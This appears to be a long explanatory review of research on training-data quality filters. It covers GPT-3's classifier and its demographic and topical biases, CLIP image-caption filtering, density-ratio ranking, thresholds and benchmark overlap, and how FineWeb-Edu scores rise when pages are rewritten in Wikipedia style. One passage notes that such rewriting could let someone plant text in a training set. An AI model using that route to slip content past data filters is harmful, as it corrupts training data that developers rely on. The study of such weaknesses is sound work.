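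The main school regression has an R-squared of 0.14, so the facts about a place account for 14 per cent of the variation in average score between schools. Demographic gaps can still be substantial, because the average scores of two groups can be far apart even when schools within each group differ a lot. Averaging also hides the variation between articles in the same newspaper, so the same facts would probably explain much less than 14 per cent of the variation between individual articles.

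The sample leaves out schools without a website and schools wealthy enough to build their own. Gururangan and colleagues also dropped areas where the typical home was worth a million dollars or more. They suspect that the missing schools would continue the trend, but they couldn't check.

### Comparison with human judgements of quality

Since nobody had rated the school articles, Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on three kinds of writing that people had already judged.

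The first comparison used about 9,900 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the score at which the shares of the two groups falling below it differ most, showed no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value corresponds to a maximum difference of about 2 percentage points, so reliable and unreliable articles would pass at almost the same rate wherever a developer put the threshold. One article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. The reliability ratings apply to outlets rather than single articles, which blurs the comparison somewhat because unreliable outlets also publish some accurate stories.

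The second set was 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, each marked by trained examiners. The correlation between the filter's scores and the marks was only 0.12, so the marks accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the scores. The scores depended far more on which of eight statements the test taker had responded to, with large differences between the statements' average scores. Five of the eight statements are shown here.

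| Statement the essay discussed | Average filter score |
|---|---|
| Most advertisements make products seem better than they are | 0.74 |
| There will be fewer cars in twenty years | 0.22 |
| Young people don't give enough time to their communities | 0.16 |
| The best way to travel is in a group with a guide | 0.05 |
| Understanding ideas matters more for students than learning facts | 0.04 |

The question and the mark together accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, nearly all of it due to the question. Differences this large between questions could hide a stronger correlation with the marks among essays on the same question, but if the correlation across all the essays is 0.12, the correlation within a question would still be only about 0.22.

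These essays are better evidence about the filter than the school articles are. Test takers don't choose their question, so the people who wrote about advertising were probably much like those who wrote about travel, which makes the comparison close to an experiment. Gururangan and colleagues note that the travel question tends to draw out personal stories, which fits the lower scores that went with "I" and "you" in the opinion pieces. They don't explain why advertising scores so high.

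The last comparison used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than the self-published fiction in a collection called BookCorpus. Some of the prize-winning books came from Books3, which was one of the reference corpora. The filter can therefore give low scores to a kind of text its designers had declared good, if that kind is rare in the reference corpora. Poetry is a small part of any large set of e-books, so its vocabulary has little influence on the filter's weights.

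### Was the filter meant to judge any of this?

OpenAI never claimed that its filter could recognise true stories or good poems. It may have aimed only to remove the menus, privacy policies and strings of search terms that fill the web, and to keep all competent prose. A filter that did this would also pass reliable and unreliable news equally often, so the news result would not show that the filter had failed. The Pulitzer result would matter little, since few web pages are verse plays.

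The evidence from the essays is harder to dismiss, because they all attempt continuous argument in English and the filter still scores them very differently by subject. A designer who wanted competent prose would have no reason to prefer essays about advertising to essays about travel, but one who wanted the crawl to cover the same subjects as Wikipedia and the news might. By that second criterion, the filter is also working as intended when it scores politics above food in the school newspapers.

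The answer therefore depends on what OpenAI intended, which it stated only loosely. It wanted higher-quality text and selected for it by similarity to the reference corpora. The filter measures that similarity well, but the evidence from the essays counts against it as a measure of quality. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of text favours some people's language over others', and they object that developers make this choice without saying so. They don't argue that examiners or prize juries have the correct standard, and they point out that 84 per cent of Pulitzer Prizes have gone to white authors and the same share to men.

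Even if a developer judges data quality only by whether the data produces a better model, the filter must be tested separately against that standard. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes training models on equal amounts of text selected with a similar filter at different strengths. According to Gururangan and colleagues' summary, aggressive filtering made the models worse at their tasks.

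### How CLIP filters images

Models that connect pictures with language learn from image-caption pairs. Web pages supply billions of these, because website owners can attach a description, called alt-text, to each image for people who can't see it. Many descriptions are useless, such as "blank" or a string of search keywords. A filter is meant to keep the pairs whose text describes the image.

The usual filter has been CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with English text. It turns an image into a list of numbers u and a text into a list of numbers v, and its training pushed the two lists to point in the same direction when the image and text belonged together. The filter's score is the cosine similarity

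s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As with GPT-3, nobody rated any pair for quality. CLIP's own training pairs serve as the reference, and OpenAI hasn't released them.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined what this filter removes. LAION-400M, one of the first large datasets built this way, kept pairs that scored above 0.3. DataComp, a research benchmark for comparing datasets, kept the top-scoring 30 per cent, which meant a threshold of 0.243 for the version of CLIP that Hong and colleagues tested. They applied that threshold to 12.8 million pairs and kept 3.84 million.

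The data doesn't record who is in a picture, so the researchers had to infer it. They searched the captions for words such as "woman", "Muslim" or "gay", and used software to detect the language of 100,000 captions. They also ran 100,000 images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, and studied the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Rekognition estimated each person's sex and age. To estimate race, and to get a second estimate of sex, the researchers used CLIP to find the most similar faces in a database of 597 people, then copied the labels those people had given themselves.

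The group labels are guesses, and they are wrong more often for some groups than others. On faces with known labels, the CLIP-based method got sex right every time and race right 91 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent for Latina women. The check is also not independent, because CLIP both sorts people into groups and scores the image-text pairs. If it represents some faces poorly, both steps may go wrong for the same people.

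### Which pairs the CLIP filter removes

The table gives the share of pairs that passed. The figure for other languages follows from those for English and the whole dataset.

| Group, as inferred | Share kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | about 20% |
| English captions that mention women | 61% |
| Single face, classed as male | 28% |
| Single face, classed as female | 25% |
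| Single face, classed as a Black man | 35% |
| Single face, classed as a Black woman | 29% |

Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Other identity words are the right baseline, rather than the 30 per cent average, because all the search terms were English and English captions generally pass more often.

Language made the largest difference. Filtering raised English's share of the captions from 36 per cent to about 57 per cent. Among the other languages, captions in common ones passed more often than those in rare ones, and Spanish, Dutch and French captions passed more often than those in most non-Western languages. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that groups with a small share of the raw data lose a larger proportion of their data.

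The same pattern appeared for sex. Before filtering, Rekognition classed 42 per cent more single-face images as male than as female. After filtering, the gap was 64 per cent. The second method showed a smaller increase, from 26 to 39 per cent, and the difference in pass rates behind it is only a little larger than chance would often produce. But among the young, female faces were more common than male ones and passed more often, while from the twenties onwards the reverse was true. This still fits exclusion amplification, because the more common group passed more often in each case.

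Faces classed as white made up two thirds of the images, but they passed the CLIP filter less often than faces classed as Latino or Black. Only faces classed as Asian had a lower pass rate. The filter therefore doesn't always pass the largest group most often, and an auditor who had looked only at language and sex would have expected the wrong result for race.

Hong and colleagues also found that captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed the filter more often when they mentioned women, while captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men. They take this as a sign that the filter favours captions that fit stereotypes, which is plausible given what others have found about CLIP. But they show the 20 widest gaps in each direction from a long list of words, some of which occurred in little more than 100 captions, so a few of the gaps may be due to chance.

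### Bias or better captions

As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, pass rates alone don't show that CLIP treats a group unfairly. Images of some groups may come more often from websites with careful captions. Stock-photo sites, which depend on accurate descriptions to sell pictures, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. If these sites carry more pictures of young women than of old women, young women will pass more often even if the filter works perfectly.

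This explanation probably doesn't fully account for the differences between languages. CLIP was trained on English text, so its scores are a poor measure of whether a Thai caption is accurate. Among English captions alone, the gaps between Western and non-Western countries were smaller, and some non-Western countries did well. This suggests that much of the geographic difference comes from CLIP's weakness in other languages rather than from how well the captions describe their images.

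Two further checks would measure the bias directly. One is to translate the captions of rejected image-caption pairs into English, keep the images the same, and count how many pairs then pass. The other is to have people who read the captions' language mark a random sample as accurate or inaccurate, then compare pass rates among the accurate captions only. If accurate captions of older women pass less often than accurate captions of younger women, better captions can't explain the difference.

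### How filters have changed since

Few developers would now build GPT-3's filter as it was, though many still train a light word-based classifier to recognise trusted text. The main change is in the text they trust. The Olmo 3 filter, for example, uses chatbot conversations, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses benchmark questions. It ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to the questions, trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10 per cent, and then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the whole collection, measured in tokens. This makes the criterion explicit but may bring new exclusions, since an interview with a graduating student resembles neither an exam question nor an encyclopaedia article. Other developers have a language model rate each page, so the filter again relies on a labeller's judgement.

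Audits of text filters have also broadened. *AboutMe* (2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves, which often mention a job or a place, to compare the effects of many English-language filters. According to Hong and colleagues, it found that removal rates differed by topic and region. It applied two cut-offs to most of the filters, keeping only the top 10 per cent of pages or removing only the bottom 10 per cent, to see which pages each filter favoured most and least. Two language detectors gave so many pages the same score that a single cut-off had to serve both purposes. Newer audits don't always match what the reference corpus would suggest. The Wikipedia-trained classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed mentions of Western men slightly more often than mentions of Western women, even though most Wikipedia editors are men.

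By 2023, researchers had begun training networks specifically to filter images instead of using CLIP. Hong and colleagues cite work showing that a more accurate CLIP model doesn't always select better training data, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model makes a fairer or more useful filter.

Some of these tests are easier than others for outsiders to repeat on newer filters. Hong and colleagues published their code, and DataComp's image data was public when they ran their audit. The essay comparison used an existing essay collection, and the news comparison used a published list of outlets. But Gururangan and colleagues released only each school's average score and withheld the school newspaper articles because the students who wrote them were minors, so anyone testing how a current filter treats rural students' writing would have to collect the articles again.

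## Whether better benchmark scores validate a filter

A developer could accept every finding about the GPT-3 filter and still see no reason to replace it, because the purpose of filtering is to produce better language models. If a model trained on the filtered pages answers more test questions correctly than one trained on the raw crawl, it may not matter whether the filter measures good writing, similarity to the news or some other property nobody can name. On this view, a page's quality is its usefulness for training, and the designers' stated criterion was only a first guess at which pages are useful.

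Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of how useful a document is for training. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM dataset, reports that 16 AI graduate students and professors judged about 500 random web documents. The filters' agreement with these judgments did not correlate with the benchmark scores of the models trained on their selections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a different result at Reflection, where the engineers' own classifier matched their hand-picked labels better than DCLM's filter did and also gave 1.35 times the computing efficiency when they trained models on its selections. But that compares only two filters, so a developer choosing between human judgments and benchmarks would have some reason to prefer the benchmarks.

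Nait Saada and colleagues found that the usual explanation for benchmark gains, that a filter selects web pages resembling its reference corpus, is mostly wrong. Their paper was first posted in October 2025 and revised in June 2026.

### How an ideal classifier ranks pages

An ideal classifier's score depends only on how probable page x is in the reference corpus, p_ref(x), and in the crawl, p_crawl(x). Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by p_crawl(x) gives

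s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x)

The score increases with the ratio r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. A page can have a high r because it is common in the reference corpus or because it is rare in the crawl.

In an invented example, both collections contain only three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of reference corpus | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
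|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step answers | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Adverts and menus | 10% | 57% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Articles are twice as common as answers in the reference corpus, so ranking by p_ref alone would put articles first. The classifier puts answers first because they are so rare in the crawl.

The example also shows that a strict filter can move the data away from its reference corpus. One way to measure the overlap between two collections is to compare their shares of each kind of text, take the smaller share, and add these up. The unfiltered crawl overlaps with the reference corpus by 3 + 40 + 10 = 53 per cent. The top 10 per cent of the crawl is 30 per cent answers and 70 per cent articles, which raises the overlap to 90 per cent. The top 3 per cent contains only answers, and the overlap drops to 30 per cent, lower than with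 no filter.

### Accuracy rises while resemblance falls

Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, with classifiers trained on different reference corpora, and varied the share of pages they kept. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text, always with enough of it to avoid repetition. They tested each model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and measured its loss on the reference corpus, a measure of how badly it predicts that text.

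| Reference corpus | ARC-Easy accuracy as filtering gets stricter | Loss on the reference corpus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca (instructions and answers) | Generally rises | Falls, then rises above its unfiltered level |
| KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text) | Generally rises | Falls, then rises above its unfiltered level |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes (explanations and instructions) | Generally rises | Falls, then rises |
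| openwebmath (mathematical web pages) | Rises, then dips | Falls, then rises |
| ARC-Easy's own questions | Rises to the highest level of all | Falls throughout |

For a model that has learned its training data perfectly, the loss is

loss on reference = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered)

H is the unpredictability of the reference corpus, which filtering doesn't change. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the filtered data predicts the reference corpus, and it is zero when the two have the same distribution. A rising loss therefore means the filtered data is becoming less like the reference corpus. This interpretation is approximate because a small model doesn't learn its data perfectly, but it fits the ranking formula.

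The team sorted the reference corpus, KnowledgePile, into ten bands by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the top band but rose sharply on the bottom band. Averaging all ten bands gives the U-shaped curve. The higher bands were also closer to ARC-Easy in subject and wording, as measured by an embedding model. Extra training on the top band alone improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

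The filter thus selects from the reference corpus as well as from the crawl, and the part it selects happens to resemble the benchmark. A comparison with importance sampling, which picks crawl pages so that their mix matches the reference corpus, supports this. In the invented example, that mix would be 60 per cent articles, 30 per cent answers and 10 per cent adverts. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on pages picked by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but had lower benchmark accuracy.

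In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used an OpenOrca filter to select 20 per cent of the crawl, then used that selection as the reference corpus for a second filter. A model trained directly on the selection reached 50.1 per cent accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1 per cent chosen by the second filter reached 53.8 per cent. They conclude that filtering can produce better training data than the reference corpus itself. However, this reference corpus was a loosely filtered fifth of the crawl, so the result may only show that a strict filter selects better training data than a lenient one.

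These results partly support the developer's argument. The filters improved accuracy even though they didn't do what their designers supposed, so judging them by resemblance to the reference corpus would have been a mistake. But OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and its classifier had learned to treat short documents as good ones. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't fix the problem, which disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the crawl examples too. ARC-Easy accuracy had still risen with this filter, so the benchmark results gave no reason to check length.

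### A test of quality that uses no labels

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of quality that doesn't depend on a labeller or a benchmark. They call one dataset better data-conditioned than another if training on the first gives a better model even for the second:

loss on B after training on A ≤ loss on B after training on B

where A is the supposedly cleaner dataset and both models see the same amount of text. With unlimited data and perfect training this could hardly happen, because the best preparation for predicting B is to study B. Real training is imperfect, though, and a model may learn grammar and facts faster from clean text, then do better on messy text as a result. If A passes the test and is large enough, there is no reason to train on B.

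The researchers first tried the test where they knew the right answer. They made a series of datasets in which a growing share of documents had their tokens shuffled into random order. Models trained on less shuffled data mostly did better on the more shuffled datasets than models trained on those datasets. Models trained on completely unshuffled text were the exception, presumably because they had never seen a shuffled document. The pattern was largely the same for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could run the test on small models before training a large one.

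Higher scores from the OpenOrca classifier did not consistently indicate better training data. When the researchers divided the crawl into separate score bands, the middle bands were better training data than both the bottom 30 per cent and the top 5 per cent. A model trained on pages from the middle bands predicted the top pages better than a model trained on the top pages did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied. They think the classifier's scores mostly reflect style and subject, and that training on one style doesn't prepare a model for all the others.

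Failing this test is weaker evidence against a filter than it may seem, because even a perfect filter could fail it. A perfect filter for educational value might keep physics lessons and reject restaurant reviews, but we wouldn't expect training on physics lessons to be the best way to learn to predict restaurant reviews. Shuffled text is an unusually simple kind of bad data because it is damaged text from the same source. The result does count against the idea that the scores measure general cleanliness, with each band a slightly more damaged version of the one above it.

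### How strict a filter should be

Anyone who cites benchmark scores in support of a filter also needs to specify its threshold, since the same classifier can improve a model at one threshold and harm it at another. Gao reported an early case in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). He copied GPT-3's method with an open classifier and made six training sets by discarding between 41 and 93 per cent of the crawl. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as filtering became stricter. Having less text can't explain the fall, because the stricter filters drew on more raw data so that every set contained 40 gigabytes.

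Gao attributes the decline in performance to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. If a score combines real quality with irrelevant features, the highest-scoring pages will have a lot of both. This alone would explain shrinking gains but not necessarily a decline. Suppose quality and the irrelevant part are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Pages that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point above average in quality, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points above. Stricter filtering still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. For performance to fall, the filter must also be removing something the model needs.

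Gao's second experiment suggests that the filter favoured text resembling the web pages in its reference corpus over good writing of other kinds. He used another classifier to estimate how much of each training set resembled books. A filter that recognised good writing of any kind should have raised the share of book-like text by removing spam. Instead, the share stayed about level until the filter had discarded roughly 60 per cent of the crawl, then fell sharply. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages from novels, began to drop at a somewhat stricter filter setting. The same happened with medical abstracts and a test based on them.

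Later studies link the best threshold to the amount of computing used in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that keeping the top 3 per cent worked best at 10^20 arithmetic operations, and predicts that keeping 30 per cent is best at 10^23. The fitted rule is

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations, so ten times more computing raises the best percentage by a factor of about 1.8. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their own experiments once they allowed for noise, and suspect that the rule depends on extrapolation.

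*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports the extreme case of this trend, in which unfiltered text can outperform filtered text. The finding came from a 670-million-token sample of raw web text, which models could train on many times, and it held only for models with at least 330 million parameters. The advantage appeared in the average loss on three text collections, one of which, FineWeb-Edu, had itself been quality-filtered. The paper predicts that skipping the filter would start to help for a 240-trillion-token crawl at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs. The power law above, if extrapolated, reaches 100 per cent at only 4 × 10^25 operations. The two predictions concern different data, since the power law comes from a collection that had already been cleaned, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on either far outside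 its range.

The advantage of unfiltered data also depends on how developers use the filtered data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) tests repeating a small filtered dataset, with a training setting adjusted to discourage overfitting. At the largest computing budget tested, this gave significantly better results than training on the larger dataset it came from. In the *Olmo 3* experiments, giving the best tiers of data more repetition consistently beat using a single cut-off. A benchmark gain therefore validates the whole recipe, including the threshold, the amount of repetition and the size of the model. A team that reuses only the classifier can't assume it will get the same gain.

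### When the filter and the benchmark favour the same text

Benchmarks mostly consist of short questions with definite answers, and many filters favour text of that kind. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, describes a direct test in which four classifiers ranked 99,965 ordinary web documents mixed with 35 questions and answers from three benchmarks. DCLM's classifier, which learned from explanations and instruction data, placed every question from two of the benchmarks in its top 5 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark questions highly. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on judgements of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, showed no strong preference for them.

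A filter like DCLM's keeps only the top 5 per cent of pages, so a benchmark question that has leaked onto one of those pages becomes 20 times as common in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) counts 32.3 per cent of ARC-Easy's questions as contaminated in DCLM's filtered dataset. Most benchmarks had lower rates in an unfiltered crawl, but that was a single recent crawl, while the DCLM data spans a decade, so the filter may not be the cause of the difference.

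Leaked test questions are probably not the main reason for the gains. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points. Selecting pages that resembled the benchmarks' separate training questions had a much larger effect. The researchers call the ten benchmarks they targeted Core and another 39 Noncore. They used three different filters to each select the top tenth of the same web collection, then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the selections.

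| Filter | Average on Core | Average on Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| Pages resembling Core questions | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Pages resembling Noncore questions | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Of the three filters, the one aimed at Core scored highest on Core and lowest on Noncore, the other 39 benchmarks. DCLM's filter is the fairer comparison, because the filter aimed at Noncore had access to all available Noncore questions, including test questions. A developer who looked only at Core would have called the filter aimed at Core the best of the three.

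The choice of benchmark also affects how large a gain looks. The filter aimed at Core reached the same ARC-Easy accuracy as no filtering with about a tenth of the computing, the largest reduction on any Core benchmark. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it needed more than half the computing. Nait Saada and colleagues sensibly ran most of their experiments on ARC-Easy, because small models can do better than chance on it, but their accuracy gains are probably larger than they would be on most other tests.

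For the same reason, a filter built for a different purpose can look worse than it is. The Gaperon team filtered for linguistic quality and reports that this did not lead to particularly strong benchmark scores. They acknowledge that other training choices may have contributed. But if the aim was a model that writes well, multiple-choice questions were a poor way to judge the filter.

### Same scores, different pages

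DCLM's filter and the one aimed at Noncore had almost the same averages on both sets of benchmarks, yet they agreed on only 32 per cent of the documents in their top tenth. Two filters can therefore keep mostly different pages and produce models that score about the same, so benchmark scores can't identify what a filter selects. One filter might exclude far more writing by students at rural schools, for example, and these benchmarks wouldn't show it.

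Agreement with held-out labels is no substitute for benchmark scores. When the same researchers tried different classifiers for predicting which pages resembled the benchmarks, fastText matched 75.4 per cent of held-out labels and a small language model matched 82.4 per cent, but the models trained on fastText's selection were slightly better than those trained on the language model's. Another classifier, trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages, was 99.5 per cent accurate but selected worse training data than either.

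If a filter's designers wanted higher scores on particular benchmarks, a gain on those benchmarks is direct evidence of success. The evidence is only indirect if they wanted educational pages, because educational text probably does help a model answer science questions, but short documents or text laid out as questions and answers might help too. A gain is also little evidence of how the filter will treat pages unlike those in the original crawl. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz got rejected documents past such filters by reformatting them in the style of Wikipedia, which designers could not have predicted from a benchmark result obtained before the reformatting.

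A more informative experiment is to rebuild the filter without the suspected shortcut, for instance by matching document lengths in its two training collections, and then train a second model on the same amount of filtered text. If the benchmark gain remains, it didn't depend on length. If the gain disappears, length or something closely tied to it was helping the model, and the designers have to decide whether they want to select for that.

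## The FineWeb-Edu filter and Wikipedia-style text

One way to test a filter for a shortcut is to rewrite pages in another style and score them again, which takes much less compute than retraining the filter and then a language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which many later filters are based on, and the scores rose. Whether that is a fault depends on which qualities the designers wanted the filter to score highly.

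### From a rubric to a classifier

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a small classifier trained to predict a large language model's ratings of web pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 using a human-written rubric for educational value. The team then trained the classifier, a linear regression, to predict the scores of about 410,000 of these pages from an embedding model's output. They left the embedding model unchanged, so training could only reweight features it already extracted. They rounded the classifier's output to a whole number and kept pages with a score of at least 3, so a raw score of roughly 2.5 was enough. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

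The rubric awards points one at a time, which worked better in the team's trials than asking for a single overall rating. The team also instructed the model in the rubric to focus on school-level material, because they didn't want it to favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

| Point | What the page must contain | How the page must present it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | No requirement, and advertising is allowed |
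| 2 | Some educational material, perhaps superficial | No requirement, and the writing can be incoherent |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula | Coherently, perhaps like a textbook introduction |
| 4 | Substantial school-level teaching material, such as exercises with solutions | In a clear, consistent style, with little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Detailed reasoning and thorough insight, with nothing too complex | In a style that is easy to follow |

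The first two points concern content. Presentation starts to count at the third, which also decides whether a page gets in, so the filter is meant to respond to style to some extent. Tidying up a muddled page about photosynthesis could properly raise its score from 2 to 3. But the filter is at fault when style makes up for missing content. A restaurant review should not reach 3 however well it is rewritten, because it contains no concepts from a school curriculum.

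The rubric looks additive, but read literally, its second point goes to pages that do not align closely with educational standards, so an excellent lesson wouldn't earn it. A sensible labeller would treat the points as levels instead, though labellers may resolve the problem in different ways.

### How closely the classifier copies Llama

The FineWeb team reports an F1 score of 82 per cent at the threshold of 3, with Llama's own scores as the correct answers. F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that belong there, with recall, the share of suitable pages that the filter keeps:

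F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the documentation published with the model, includes a table from which precision and recall can be calculated for 46,867 held-out pages. Llama gave 4,339 of these pages a score of at least 3. The classifier kept 2,679 of them, a recall of 62 per cent. It also kept 834 pages that Llama had scored lower, so its precision was 76 per cent. The F1 for kept pages is therefore only 68 per cent. The published figure is probably an average of that and the F1 for rejected pages, which is 97 per cent because more than nine in ten pages are easy to reject.

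Most differences between the classifier's scores and Llama's were small. Of the 834 pages that the classifier kept but Llama's scores would have rejected, Llama had given 764 a 2. The classifier also rarely gave the top score, assigning a 5 to only one of the 125 pages that Llama had scored 5. Hugging Face warns that at the higher scores the classifier "might overfit to academic looking content", and the rewriting experiment tests a similar possibility.

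### 100,000 pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, change only style and formatting, and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with two Nvidia classifiers used to build Nemotron-CC.

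| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that crossed the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu, whereas the body gives 6 per cent for it and 7 per cent for the Mixtral version, but the difference hardly matters. The more important result is that FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least, yet it let more pages across the threshold than the Nemotron version did. This can happen because the average covers all pages, including many that go from 0.5 to 1 and are still rejected.

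Six per cent sounds small until one compares it with how little the filter normally keeps. In Hugging Face's held-out table, the classifier passed 7.5 per cent of pages. If about the same share of the 100,000 originals passed, and all of those still passed after rewriting, the newly admitted pages would make up

6 / (7.5 + 6) = 44%

of the rewritten pages that got in. Of course, nobody has rewritten the whole web in this way. But someone who wanted to plant text in a training set could rewrite their own pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz worry about exactly that.

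One example shows a clear mistake. A chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The Wikipedia-style version, which has a heading and begins "A user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76. That rounds to 3, enough for FineWeb-Edu, although the page still teaches nothing on a school curriculum. The Wikipedia style also raised the score of a blogger's invitation to reply to her haiku from −0.04 to 1.79, but barely changed that of a teaching resource about binary code, which was already 4.17.

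The researchers also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median for the originals. The effect therefore isn't limited to a few subjects that suit an encyclopaedia.

Subject still matters a great deal, and science pages were among the highest scoring in either style. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, for models trained on FineWeb with and without the educational filter. The filter lowered perplexity from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia articles about mathematics and logic, but raised it from 13.7 to 19.0 on those about the arts and entertainment. If the filter selected only for Wikipedia's style, it should have lowered perplexity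 on both. Perplexity rose most on informal writing, from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on tweets in White-aligned English.

### What else the rewriting may have changed

The experiment compares each original page with a single rewritten version, so the rise of 0.30 includes the effect of every change Qwen made, and only some of those changes are Wikipedia style.

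A language model asked to restructure a page will usually also correct the grammar, drop stray fragments and put the main subject first. Coherence is one of the rubric's criteria, so part of the rise in score may be deserved. Qwen also sometimes failed to follow its instructions. Its version of the binary-code page ends with a sentence recommending it to educators, which the original did not contain. This had no visible effect on a page that already scored above 4, but a similar sentence might raise the score of a weaker page.

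The order of the text could matter too. All three classifiers read at most 512 tokens, or perhaps 400 words. On a longer page, a rewrite that opens with a summary can move material within the limit that was previously beyond it. Repeating the analysis only on pages where both versions fit within the limit would show how much this contributes, and the existing scores should be enough to do it.

The three classifiers are also not independent confirmations, because they all use the same embedding model, even though their labels came from different language models. If the embedding model places encyclopaedic prose close to educational prose, any classifier built on it may respond to the encyclopaedic style, whichever language model supplied the labels.

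A better experiment would control for the effect of rewriting, for example by rewriting a page into Wikipedia style and then back into its original style, so that both versions compared are machine-rewritten. It should also vary the content, for example by scoring a photosynthesis lesson and a tea review, each written in a chatty and an encyclopaedic style. By the rubric, the tea review should stay near the bottom in both styles, while the lesson could gain a point from clearer writing. A few hundred such sets, with people checking that the facts match, would show whether good style adds to good content or substitutes for it.

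Rewriting textbook passages as forum posts with the same facts would also be informative. If the passages then fall below the threshold, the filter is rejecting useful pages as well as admitting useless ones. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report how many pages rose above the threshold after rewriting but not how many fell below it.

### Whether the error comes from Llama or the classifier

The classifier could have learned its preference from Llama's scores or developed one that Llama doesn't share. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rescore 100 pages. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the original labeller. The researchers conclude that a significant part of the filter's shortcomings comes from the language model's labels.

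The result suggests that Llama scores these pages too high, but the pages were far from typical. The researchers chose pages with large changes in score and sampled those pages evenly across Llama's range of scores.

Drawing evenly can produce a gap by itself. Llama's average score on Hugging Face's held-out pages is about 1.3, whereas a sample spread evenly from 0 to 5 averages 2.5. Such a sample contains far more high scores than the web does, and some pages have high scores because Llama overrated them. Suppose that, across the whole web, students and Llama would give the same average score with the same spread, and that their scores correlate at 0.7. On an evenly spread sample, the students' average would then be about

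1.3 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.3) = 2.14

which is 0.36 below Llama's, even though Llama isn't generous overall. The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, but this effect could plausibly account for nearly half of the 0.77.

There is a more basic problem. A gap between people and Llama doesn't show that Llama responds to style. If Llama gave every page 0.77 points too many, the designers could correct the error by raising the threshold. To locate the response to style, people and Llama would both have to score the original and the rewritten version of each page. Writing "rise" for the rewritten version's score minus the original's, the classifier's rise splits into three parts:

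classifier's rise = people's rise + (Llama's rise − people's rise) + (classifier's rise − Llama's rise)

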